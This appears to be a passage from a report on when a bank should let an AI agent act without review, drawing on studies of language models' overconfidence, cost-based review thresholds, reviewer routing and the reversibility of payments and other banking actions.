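So far, the examples have mostly assumed that the score was calibrated to begin with. For language models and agents, that is often untrue.

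*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short coding problems before trying them. All the models overestimated their success, though most did better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident, but there was no such trend for Llama or GPT.

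The table shows average stated confidence and actual success in three later studies of longer tasks. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates after the work was finished, and Suvarna and colleagues asked before it began. The figures from Sánchez cover only answers with at least 90% stated confidence, in tests that mixed in irrelevant documents.

| Source and task | Model | Stated confidence | Actually right |
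|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues: software changes | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Suvarna and colleagues: command-line tasks, easier set | GLM-5.2 | about 86% | 73% |
| | Tmax-9B | about 77% | 55% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | about 80% | 42% |
| Sánchez: finance questions | GPT-5.6-sol | 98% | 81% |
| | Fable 5 | 94% | 89% |

Every model in the table was overconfident, by 5 to 55 points. The tasks differ too much to rank models across studies, but the models within Suvarna and colleagues' tests can be compared fairly. Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B are small enough to run on a consumer device, while GLM-5.2 is much larger. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

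The small model, Qwen3.5-9B, also judged finished work poorly. On another task, it rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful when only one was. A bank that uses a small model as its verifier to save money should test it as carefully as the model it checks.

A confidence score that rises as accuracy falls is worse than one that is merely too high. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined how six models judged the age of a text's author. For three of them, including GPT-4o, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. Sending their low-confidence answers to a person would have directed reviewers away from the errors. The task was narrow and had little to do with banking, but the result shows why a bank should test whether higher scores go with higher accuracy on its own work.

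#### Evidence from finance

Sánchez's study is the closest of these to a bank analyst's work. GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%, so a threshold at that level would have let almost all of them through. Fable 5's confidence scores covered a wider range. When it had only the relevant documents, its answers in the top band had an average confidence of 94.5% and were right 94.8% of the time. The grading somewhat exaggerates the overconfidence because it marked some correct answers wrong for an unexpected format, such as a different date style.

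*ICBCBench* (Li, Tang et al., 2026), a project led by the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and several universities, tested 19 AI systems on 80 difficult finance questions with definite answers. The most accurate system got 59% right. Calibration errors ranged from 39% to 88% on a measure that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. These figures may be too high, because the grading software recorded a confidence of 100% whenever a system didn't provide one. They also come from questions that most systems got wrong, and a bank would be unlikely to automate work at that level of accuracy.

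There is a method for testing models' forecasts of market prices, but not yet much evidence. In *FinBench*, Ghosh (2026) asks models for the probability that a price will rise and withholds information from after the forecast date. The published pilot has only 33 forecasts, covering three securities on one trading day.

#### Signs of improvement

Some models now do well on short questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,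 was newer than several models that beat it.

It is less clear whether longer reasoning helps. In the same tests, GPT-5 was better calibrated at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from a prediction market, and a version of GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the highest calibration error, at 39.5 points. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 12 points. Reasoning may help more with calculations and puzzles than with predicting events.

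Kim and colleagues found that models from June 2026 were overconfident about the portraits, while the leading models from July had improved. None of these studies covers the newest models available in December 2026, so a bank should treat the figures as a reason to run its own tests, not as an estimate of what it will find.

### What better scores can repair

A bank can reduce some of these problems by getting better scores. This works well when the average hides a weak group, and it works after a delay when conditions change. It can also work for chains of steps if the agent acts only at the end. Better scores help much less with manipulation, shared faults and scores that measure the wrong thing.

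#### Separate calibration for each group

For the large payments, the bank can use subgroup calibration, checking and correcting the scores separately for each group. The 200 largest payments would then get a score of 90% and the others about 99.2%. At a threshold of 99%, all the large payments would go to analysts, who could catch up to 20 of the 100 errors by reviewing 2% of the payments.

This requires the bank to know which groups matter and to have enough data on each. With 20 errors in 200 large payments, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 15%. If the bank divides its 10,000 payments by five sizes, four types of customer and ten countries, it has 200 groups with an average of 50 payments each, far too few to confirm an error rate of 1%. Merging groups gives each one enough data but can again hide a group with a high error rate.

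Recalibration also can't fix a poor ranking. Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, which cut their expected calibration error from 42 points to 1. But the original estimates ranked a working solution above a broken one only 58% of the time, and the corrected ones do no better. The corrected estimates would stop a bank from trusting the agent too much, but they would do little to help it choose which cases to automate.

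Training can improve the ranking itself. Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict whether it would complete household tasks in a text-based simulation. Training cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A similar agent in a bank might learn to predict more errors on foreign invoices without being able to identify which ones it had misread.

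Better prompts can also improve calibration. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a new way of asking models for their confidence reduced calibration error when they checked whether a text was faithful to its source. The method made older models less accurate, but not leading models released after 2025.

#### Monitoring for change

The Financial Stability Board recommends ongoing monitoring of AI performance, but random checks take time to reveal a change. Suppose a bank automates 1,000 payments a day and analysts check 50 of them. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the analysts should find about ten errors in a week instead of three or four. By the end of that week, the bank has made about 140 more wrong payments than it expected. With fraud, the delay can be longer, because a payment may look genuine until the customer reports it.

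That may be acceptable for internal notes. For large wires, the bank would learn about the change from the losses.

#### Faults that remain

When the score concerns the wrong question, the bank usually needs a different check. Ordinary software can search the payment records for duplicates and compare an account number with the one on file. Access rules can establish whether the agent is allowed to pay. The bank could also train a model to predict whether it will later regret a payment, which is closer to the right question. That would require reliable records of past mistakes, though, and even a high probability of a good outcome wouldn't authorize an agent that lacked permission to pay.

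A bank can make manipulation harder by taking its score from a verifier that never reads the supplier's text, and by not revealing how close a rejected payment came to passing. It can also retrain its fraud model on new attacks. Even so, a score calibrated on past attacks may not be calibrated for the next one, because the criminal can choose that attack after the bank has set the threshold.

Shared faults can remain even if every individual score is right, because a payment's score doesn't measure how many other payments would fail with it. To limit the loss from a shared fault, the bank has to cap the number or total value of payments that can run before someone checks the results.

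## Setting the threshold by the cost of an error

Chow's rule gives a single threshold, which works for fraud alerts if every mistake costs about $400. But the supplier-invoice agent writes notes, places holds and sends wires, so no single figure can represent what each mistake would cost.

### A threshold for each size of loss

To decide whether one action needs a review, the bank needs four numbers:

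- *p*, the chance that the action is right
- *L*, the loss if it is wrong, after subtracting anything the bank gets back
- *r*, the cost of a review
- *d*, the share of errors that a reviewer catches

Acting automatically has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*. If a person reviews the action first, the bank pays *r* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, for a total of *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Acting automatically is cheaper when:

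(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* < *r*

The left side is the average saving from a review. Rearranged, the condition for acting without a person is:

*p* > 1 − *r* ÷ (*d* × *L*)

If reviewers catch every error, *d* is 1 and the rule reduces to Chow's. The table assumes that a review costs $20 and catches 80% of errors. The losses for the note and the hold are invented, and the loss for the wire assumes that the bank recovers nothing.

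| Action | Loss if wrong | Confidence needed to skip review | Average saving from a review at 99.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal note | $50 | 50% | $0.20 |
| Temporary hold | $400 | 93.75% | $1.60 |
| Small supplier payment | $5,000 | 99.5% | $20 |
| Large wire | $2,000,000 | 99.99875% | $8,000 |

The agent's note, hold and wire all had a confidence score of 99.5%. The note and the hold can run without review, because a $20 review of either would save less than $2. The wire should go to a person, because the bank could skip the review only if such wires went wrong less than once in 80,000 times. At this score, a review breaks even on a $5,000 payment. If an error would cost less than $25, a review is never worthwhile, even if the action is certain to be wrong.

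Recovering part of a mistaken payment can considerably lower the required confidence. If the bank could get back 90% of a mistaken $5,000 payment, the loss would be $500 and the required confidence would be 95%. Recovery is often much lower. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports that Brazil's official mechanism for recovering fraudulent transfers on the instant-payment system Pix returned only 9% of the accepted contested value in 2025.

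A reviewer who misses one error in five still leaves an expected loss of $2,000 on the wire, so a second reviewer with the same catch rate would save another $1,600 for $20. If the reviewers' errors were independent, the bank should pay for four reviews, because a fifth would cost more than it saved. But two people reading the same forged invoice are likely to make the same mistake, so the bank would probably gain more from another kind of check, such as phoning the supplier on a number it already has.

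Oddly, the rule also lowers the required confidence when reviewers miss more errors. If they catch only 20% of errors, the required confidence for a $5,000 payment falls from 99.5% to 98%. It falls because a review is worth less, not because the payment is safer. In that case, the bank should consider refusing the payment or asking for more evidence.

### Elkan's rule for any decision

The same reasoning applies when the bank can refuse an action outright. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) sets out the general rule of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. Sometimes this means acting as if the less likely outcome were true. Elkan's example is a large card purchase that the bank should refuse even though it is probably legitimate.

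Elkan's card example uses illustrative values. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20, because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate purchase earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. With these values, the bank should refuse a $50 purchase if the chance of fraud is above 23%. The threshold falls to 3.8% for a $1,000 purchase and 2.2% for a $9,000 purchase, so the bank should refuse a $9,000 purchase even if it is 97% likely to be legitimate.

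In this example, the limit never falls below about 2%, however large the purchase, because the income lost by refusing also grows with the amount. In the previous table, a review costs $20 whatever the amount, so the confidence needed to skip it keeps rising toward 100% as the amount grows.

Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different baselines. A public dataset of German loan applicants assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same amount of money whoever applied, so correct and mistaken refusals should have the same cost. The 1 is interest the bank didn't earn, which should be counted instead as a gain on loans that are repaid.

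Under both versions, the bank should lend to an applicant if the chance of default is below one in six, but the totals differ. Elkan compared a group containing one applicant of each kind (good accepted, good refused, bad accepted and bad refused) with a group of four borrowers who all repay. The bank is better off by 8 with the four good borrowers, but the difference calculated from the faulty costs is only 6. A bank that used such totals to compare two gates could misjudge how much one of them saves.

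### The cost to genuine customers

A review also delays the action, and most of the customers who wait have done nothing wrong. Some of them will have their payment stopped by mistake. If *k* is the average cost of a review to a genuine customer, acting automatically is cheaper when:

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* < *r* + *p* × *k*

Suppose a delay costs a customer $5, and reviewers wrongly stop 3% of genuine payments, at a cost of $100 each. Then *k* is $8, and the required confidence for a $5,000 payment falls slightly, from 99.5% to 99.3%. But if the customer is buying a house and the delay would cost $500 in penalties, the required confidence falls to about 88%. The bank can't infer the cost of a delay from the payment amount, but it could ask the customer about deadlines.

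*FraudFox* (2026) works out a similar boundary for customer orders, using the price, the fraud score, the cost of an investigation and the cost of friction. The cost of friction includes lost future business or a coupon for an honest customer who has been investigated. The paper rejects the simple rule of investigating any order whose price multiplied by its chance of fraud exceeds a fixed amount. One problem with that rule, as the formula above shows, is that the cost of a review also depends on how likely the customer is to be honest.

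Wrongly blocked payments matter more when the fraud model is weak. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated Pix payments and assumed that blocking a legitimate one costs 50 reais plus 2% of the amount. With a good fraud model, this cost was small compared with the fraud losses, and halving it or multiplying it by ten did not change the ranking of the rules they tested. They then degraded the model until it gave a huge number of payments the maximum score. A rule that blocked the highest-scoring payments now blocked about 423,000 legitimate ones in 20 days, and the combined cost of fraud and wrongful blocks was ten times the cost of letting every payment through.

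For very small payments, even a cheap review costs too much. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) studied payments made by AI agents, with a median of $0.007. At an assumed $1 per review, running the fraud detector on the test traffic cost $138 and protected $18 of payments. Even at $0.10 per review, running the detector cost more than it protected. The study concludes that when payments are this small, human review is useful only for an agent as a whole, not for individual payments, and only once there is enough evidence against that agent. With the same detector and $1 reviews, the problem largely disappears when the median payment is above about $0.50.

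### Ranking an agent's actions by consequence

Zhang and colleagues tested how much an agent's gate gains from considering consequences. Their routing system, CASEL, estimates the chance that each action will fail and how bad the failure would be, on a scale from 0 to 1. It has six possible responses:

- run the action directly
- verify it with an automated check
- try it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system
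- ask the user to clarify the request
- get a person's approval
- abstain from acting

For each possible response, CASEL adds the expected remaining harm and the cost of computing and people's time, then generally picks the response with the lowest total. If the only options were to run the action or get approval, this would be much the same comparison as in the rule above.

The test was a simulation, repeated 20 times with 6,000 tasks of 20 actions each. The actions were 58% read-only, 28% reversible changes and 14% irreversible. The researchers assumed that verification leaves 42% of errors in place, a sandbox 15% and approval 4%. Sandboxes were available only for reversible changes, and approval only for irreversible actions with an estimated consequence of at least 0.55. The main comparison did not include clarification, and none of the tests used abstention.

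A task counted as harmful if at least one failed action had a consequence of 0.45 or more. With no checks, 32.8% of tasks were harmful. The table compares CASEL with three simpler gates, which each rank actions by one measure and apply the strongest available check to the top-ranked actions. All four had the same checks available and used the same amount of compute.

| Gate | Harmful tasks | Average harm per task | Tasks with no failed action | Actions sent for approval |
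|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by chance of failure | 14.75% | 0.184 | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Ranked by consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Ranked by chance × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 47.0% | 8.7% |

Ranking actions by their chance of failure, as a confidence threshold does, produced the most tasks without a failed action but also the most harm, because it used checks on errors that hardly mattered. Ranking by consequence alone produced the fewest harmful tasks but let through more small errors, so average harm was higher than when the gate used both measures.

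CASEL did not reduce harm more than the simple gate that multiplies the two measures, but it sent about 30% fewer actions to a person for approval. The simple gate needed about 65 more approvals than CASEL for each additional harmful task it avoided. At $20 per approval, that is $1,300, so a bank whose serious errors cost much more might prefer the simple gate.

Calibration mattered less than consequences in these tests. When the researchers gave CASEL uncalibrated scores, the share of harmful tasks rose by 1.2 points, to 8.22%. They also tried giving each task a budget for expected harm, which raised the share to 11.82% with the same amount of computation, because the system checked low-risk actions once a task had used up its budget.

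In a separate test, 10% of actions lacked information about what the user wanted, which verification and sandboxes can't supply. Letting CASEL ask for clarification reduced harmful tasks from 19.1% to 8.4%.

#### What the simulation assumes

The harm figures depend on the assumption that approval removes 96% of errors. When the researchers halved the effectiveness of every check, 21.0% of CASEL's tasks were harmful, compared with 24.3% for the gate that ranked tasks by chance of failure. This reduced CASEL's lead from 7.7 percentage points to 3.3.

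Zhang and colleagues attribute most of CASEL's gain to matching the check to how reversible the action is. They base this on a version without this feature, in which 15.53% of tasks were harmful. But that version could only verify actions, so it also lost the two strongest checks, sandboxes and approval. The test therefore can't separate the value of knowing whether an action is reversible from the value of having stronger checks. A fairer comparison would keep every check and hide only the information about reversibility.

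Most of the simulated consequences also fall in a narrow range, between 0.02 and 1, so the worst of these errors is about 50 times as bad as the mildest. In the supplier example, a mistaken wire costs 40,000 times as much as a mistaken note. Ignoring consequences could therefore do more damage in a bank than it did in the simulation.

### When there are too few reviewers

The rule assumes that the bank can buy as many $20 reviews as it wants. If it can do only 60 a day, but review would save more than $20 on each of 100 actions a day, it should review the 60 with the largest savings. If the smallest of those savings is $45, each review effectively costs $45, because using it on another action would mean giving up that saving. The required confidence for a $5,000 loss then falls from 99.5% to 98.9%.

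A bank can also account for its limit on reviews when it trains the model. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) shows that the best rule under a fixed review capacity is equivalent to an ordinary rule that assumes a different fraud rate. Developers can produce that effect by reweighting fraudulent and genuine cases in training.

Queues matter when reviews have a deadline. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated a bank that can hold a suspicious Pix payment for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night, after which the payment goes through unless an analyst has refused it. They compared two rules. The first used fixed cut-offs, blocking the payments with the highest scores and holding those with the next highest for review. The second blocked no payments automatically and held fewer as the queue grew.

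With six analysts, fraudsters kept 12% of the money they went after under the fixed rule, compared with 22% under the rule that responded to the queue. With three analysts, they kept just over 31% under either rule, and 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired before anyone reviewed them, compared with 12% for the other rule. If analysts catch 80% of the frauds they review but reach only 23% of the alerts in time, they catch 18% overall.

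When analysts' shifts followed the hours when payments arrived, only 2% of the fixed rule's alerts expired, compared with 52% when the same number of working hours was spread evenly over the day. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly and accurately the analysts work.

#### Sending each alert to the right analyst

Learning-to-defer systems can also assign each alert to a particular analyst. Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and the University of Lisbon tested this in two studies. Both used a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications modeled on real ones. A false alarm here means the bank turns away an honest applicant.

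In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 analysts and tested several ways of sharing work among them in 300 scenarios. The simplest method declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, gave the next highest to analysts at random, and accepted the rest. With the full pool of analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 16% to 19% compared with the model alone. Two other methods tried to predict which analyst would do best on each case, but did worse than random assignment. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few frauds. One of these methods did best when the analysts' behavior was easier to predict, for example when they mostly followed the model's score.

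A later system, DeCCaF, had more success. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict how likely each of nine simulated analysts was to be right about a case. A second program then assigned a whole batch of alerts at once, keeping within each analyst's workload limit. DeCCaF needs only one analyst's past decision on each case, which is closer to the records a bank would have.

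The researchers varied the relative cost of the two kinds of error and the number of alerts. The table shows the average cost of errors per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud costs 1. Costs are comparable only within a row.

| Honest applications flagged | False alarms that cost as much as one missed fraud | Model alone | Random sharing | Earlier deferral method | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
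| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and clearly did best in five of the six scenarios. In the first row, it did about as well as assigning alerts at random. When a missed fraud cost as much as 88 false alarms, its predictions of which analyst would be right were worse than chance. A bank therefore can't assume that routing alerts this way will help most where missed frauds are most expensive.

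Neither study shows how well real analysts would do. In the DeCCaF tests, the researchers designed the simulated analysts so that, on average, using them cost less than rejecting every flagged application, which guaranteed that human review would have some value.

### Estimating the loss

The weakest part of the cost-based rule is *L*. A bank can measure how long a review takes and estimate *p* from past cases, but it may have little evidence about what a serious error would cost.

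Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming a figure. *SecureBank* (2025) counts a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false alarm and states that this is an assumption for the experiment. At the threshold it chose, 13 missed frauds accounted for 650 of the 684 units of cost on the validation data, so the total depends heavily on that assumption. The Feedzai studies instead chose a threshold that flagged 5% of honest applicants, then calculated the relative costs that would justify it. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it doesn't show whether the threshold was right for a bank.

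Costs also vary from case to case. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) is a short notice about work with B. Zadrozny that separately estimates the probability and the cost for each new case, treating both as unknown. This approach requires data on past losses.

#### Rare and very large losses

Suppose that 99% of an agent's payment errors cost $1,000 and 1% cost $2 million. The average loss is $20,990, so the bank should require 99.88% confidence. A bank that has seen only 50 errors has a 61% chance of never having seen a large one. If it hasn't, it would estimate the average loss at $1,000 and let payments through at 97.5% confidence, accepting about 21 times as many errors as it should.

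Late fraud reports also make the chance of an error harder to estimate. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that a bank can't guarantee today's error rate from past outcomes without assuming something about how quickly the rate can change. Two banks could have identical records so far, even if the payments still awaiting an outcome are all legitimate at one and all fraudulent at the other.

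Deng recommends random audits of automated decisions, but these use the same analysts as ordinary reviews. In tests on three public datasets, the method automated 67% to 84% of cases, but the total review workload still equaled 24% to 46% of cases. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many eventually added more work than they saved.

When a bank is unsure of the size of a large loss, guessing too low is more expensive than guessing too high. Suppose a review costs $20 and the true loss is $2 million. If the bank assumes $200,000, it will skip some reviews that would have saved up to $200 each on average. If it assumes $20 million, it will pay for some reviews that save as little as $2 on average, wasting at most $18 each.

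A rough estimate of the loss is often enough. If an action has a 99.5% chance of being right, a review is worthwhile whenever the loss from an error is above $5,000. The bank can therefore send the large wire for human review without knowing whether a mistake would cost $1 million or $2 million. But the average loss may understate the danger of an error large enough to threaten the bank, because the rule treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2 million the same as a certain loss of $2.

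#### Losses that fall on other people

A bank that counts only its own losses may miss much of the harm an error causes. A wrongly rejected applicant may lose access to credit, while the bank loses only the profit from one account. A total can also hide who is affected. In the FiFAR tests, the model working alone rejected honest applicants in one age group about three times as often as in the other. Models trained on this data tend to raise more false alarms about people aged 50 and over.

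Whether the bank counts other people's losses can change the decision. Suppose fraudsters take $5,000 from a customer who has no right to a refund, and the bank spends $50 handling the complaint. If the bank counts only its own $50, it needs 50% confidence to release such a payment without review. If it includes the customer's loss, it needs 99.5%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the law or the bank's own policy has to determine which losses count.

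## Which banking actions can be undone, and how a gate uses that

The loss from a wrong payment depends on how much of the money the bank recovers. If a bank credits $5,000 to the wrong customer's account, its staff can move the money back the same afternoon. If it wires the $5,000 to another bank, it has to ask for it back, and the other bank may refuse.

The recovery share is the fraction of a loss that the bank can get back after it finds the error. It tends to fall over time, because the recipient can spend the money or send it elsewhere. An action is irreversible if, once it has taken effect, the bank can't undo its effects by its own means at a tolerable cost. Many banking actions are partly reversible.

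### Who can reverse a payment

For payments, the answer depends mainly on the payment system's rules and on who holds the money.

| Payment | Who can reverse it | Time limit | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry between two accounts at the same bank | The bank | None, but the customer may spend the money first | Nobody outside the bank |
| Card payment | The cardholder's bank, through a dispute called a chargeback | Often about 120 days | Nobody's, but the merchant can contest it |
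| ACH payment (US) | The sender, with a second payment in the opposite direction | Five banking days after settlement | Not the payee's, but the receiving bank can refuse |
| Fedwire transfer (US) | The receiving bank, for certain mistakes | No fixed limit | The receiving bank's |
| FedNow transfer (US) | The receiving bank | The sender should ask within 60 days, except in cases of fraud | The receiving bank's |
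| UK Faster Payment | The receiving bank | No guaranteed period | Usually the recipient's |
| Stablecoin transfer | The recipient | None | The recipient's |

A chargeback takes the money from the merchant's bank, which normally recovers it from the merchant. The merchant may win the dispute by showing, for example, that the customer received the goods.

The automated clearing house (ACH) network carries US payments such as wages and supplier bills in batches. A sender can't recall a payment once the network's operator has received it, according to Macha's *Reversals*, a guide from a payments association. Instead, the sender can submit a reversal to take the money back out of the payee's account. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, allows reversals only within five banking days and only for specific errors, according to its *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). Stockman Bank's *Reversals*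 lists these errors as a wrong amount, a wrong account number, a duplicate payment and a wrong date. A reversal doesn't need the payee's consent, but the receiving bank isn't obliged to process it and can return it if the account is empty.

Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* describes a rule that lets the sending bank request the return of an ACH payment for any reason. The receiving bank must reply within ten banking days, but it can refuse.

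Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, carries payments of all sizes. According to the Federal Reserve Board, the average in 2024 was $5.4 million and the median was about $18,000. Forvis Mazars (2025), an accounting firm, describes the transfers as immediate, final and irrevocable. A mistaken wire can still come back if the receiving bank cooperates, but state law limits when this can happen. New York's version appears in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*:

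- Before the receiving bank accepts the order, the sender can cancel it alone, as long as the notice leaves the bank a reasonable chance to act.
- After acceptance, the receiving bank has to agree, unless the payment system's own rules allow the cancellation.
- Once the recipient's bank has accepted, cancellation works only if the payment was unauthorized, a duplicate, too large, or sent to someone who wasn't entitled to it.

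Even then, the recipient's bank can reclaim the money from the recipient only as far as the law on mistaken payments allows. The sender normally has to cover the receiving bank's losses and expenses, including reasonable legal fees.

FedNow is the Federal Reserve's instant-payment service. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022) require the recipient's bank to credit the recipient immediately after accepting a payment. A sender who then spots a mistake can file a return request. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) recommend that the receiving bank respond by midnight on the next business day. The bank can return all the money, part of it or none, or take up to ten business days to investigate.

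UK Faster Payments normally arrive within seconds, and the sending bank can't reverse them. It can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but that bank usually needs the recipient's agreement.

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Once its network confirms a transfer, only the recipient can send the tokens back. Some issuers can freeze tokens at a given address, which stops a thief from spending them but doesn't return them to the sender.

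### Reversing a payment and repaying the victim

A fraud victim can get their money back even when nobody reverses the payment. In the UK, this often happens after authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse eligible victims unless the customer was grossly negligent. The requirement covers Faster Payments and CHAPS, the UK's high-value payment system, up to £85,000 per claim, according to Frontier Economics (2026), a consultancy that evaluated the policy.

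Suppose a criminal tricks a customer into sending £10,000. The customer's bank refunds the money, and the bank that received the payment contributes half, as the law firm Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) explains. The customer's bank can deduct up to £100 from the refund. If nobody recovers anything from the criminal, the customer loses at most £100 and each bank loses about £5,000. If the customer had sent £200,000, the required refund would be capped at £85,000, leaving the customer £115,000 short.

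In the first year of the rules, victims got back about £173 million, or 88% of the money lost in the cases counted, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*. This figure doesn't measure how much the banks recovered from the criminals.

Reimbursement can also reduce fraud by giving banks a reason to prevent it, but the evidence is mixed. The Payment Systems Regulator, which commissioned the Frontier Economics evaluation, reported that the policy had cut losses by an estimated £73 million a year. However, the evaluation, as quoted in LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year*, describes that figure as consumers' net benefit from better reimbursement and reduced fraud combined.

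The industry body UK Finance found that APP fraud losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. In the first half of 2026, they were £316 million, up 22% on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). According to LBC, UK Finance's figures differ from Frontier Economics' because Frontier Economics counted scams when they happened, while UK Finance counted them when the bank closed the claim, which can be much later.

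A bank setting up a gate should keep reimbursement out of the recovery share. Otherwise a £10,000 fraud would appear to cost nothing, even though two banks had paid for it. A reimbursement scheme also wouldn't help with the supplier agent's $2 million wire, because the bank is the payer.

### Actions other than payments

Banks must report suspected money laundering to the authorities. A bank can correct a suspicious-activity report after filing it, but it can't undo an investigation that the original report prompted. Waiting is also risky, because the law sets a deadline for filing, generally 30 days from detection in the United States.

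A bank can reopen a closed account, but by then the customer's salary may have bounced and the rent may be late. Similarly, an applicant who was buying a house may lose it to another buyer even if the bank reverses its credit refusal the next day.

A bank can follow a mistaken message with a correction. That may be enough if the message gave the wrong fee, but not if it contained another customer's balance, because the recipient has already seen it.

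In each of these cases, the bank can restore its own records, but doing so does not undo what happened to the customer. A gate that checks only whether the software has an "undo" function would wrongly treat these actions as reversible.

### Two ways to classify actions

A bank can't write a separate rule for every possible action, so it groups actions with similar consequences and reversibility into action classes, and a gate treats all actions in a class alike. Hsu and colleagues propose twelve classes.

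| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up transactions or policies | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyze | Score, simulate, reconcile | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, code, draft filings | Full |
| A4 Recommend or route | Escalate a case, set priorities | Full |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Semi-reversible |
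| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Place a hold, block a card | Partial |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire, execute a payment | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Suspicious-activity reports | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and increases risk |
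| A12 Delegate | Create another agent or give it credentials | Increases what agents can do |

On this scale alone, an agent that reads records without supervision ranks as less risky than one that drafts a wire for a person to approve with one click. The sensitivity of the data can change that ranking, so Hsu and colleagues record it separately. They leave the choice of controls to banks and regulators, unlike Singapore's more prescriptive SAFR framework.

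These classes are easy to apply because the type of action usually determines the class. But they don't distinguish a wire from an ACH payment. Both are in A9, even though the sender has five banking days to reverse certain errors in an ACH payment.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classify actions by how the bank or other user could recover from them.

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested rule for an agent |
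|---|---|---|
| R0 No effect | Nothing to recover | Act |
| R1 Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier version | Act, then notify |
| R2 Compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3 Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 Irreversible | No way to recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone |

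An action belongs in R1 only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. An action with an audit log may meet only the first of these conditions.

In the supplier example, the internal note is in A5 and probably R1. The temporary hold is in A8 and R2, because the bank can lift the hold and pay the supplier interest for the delay. The wire is in A9 and at least R3, because recovering it depends on another bank. If the recipient has already emptied the account, the loss may be permanent, and the wire would then be R4. The bank doesn't need to decide between R3 and R4 before routing the wire, because a person must approve it in either case.

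Waghmare and Sufi's classes take more work to assign, and people can disagree about them. The researchers listed 536 tools that agents can use, with a draft class for each. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were more cautious. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it, and a bank can determine both for its own systems.

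### Testing whether undo works

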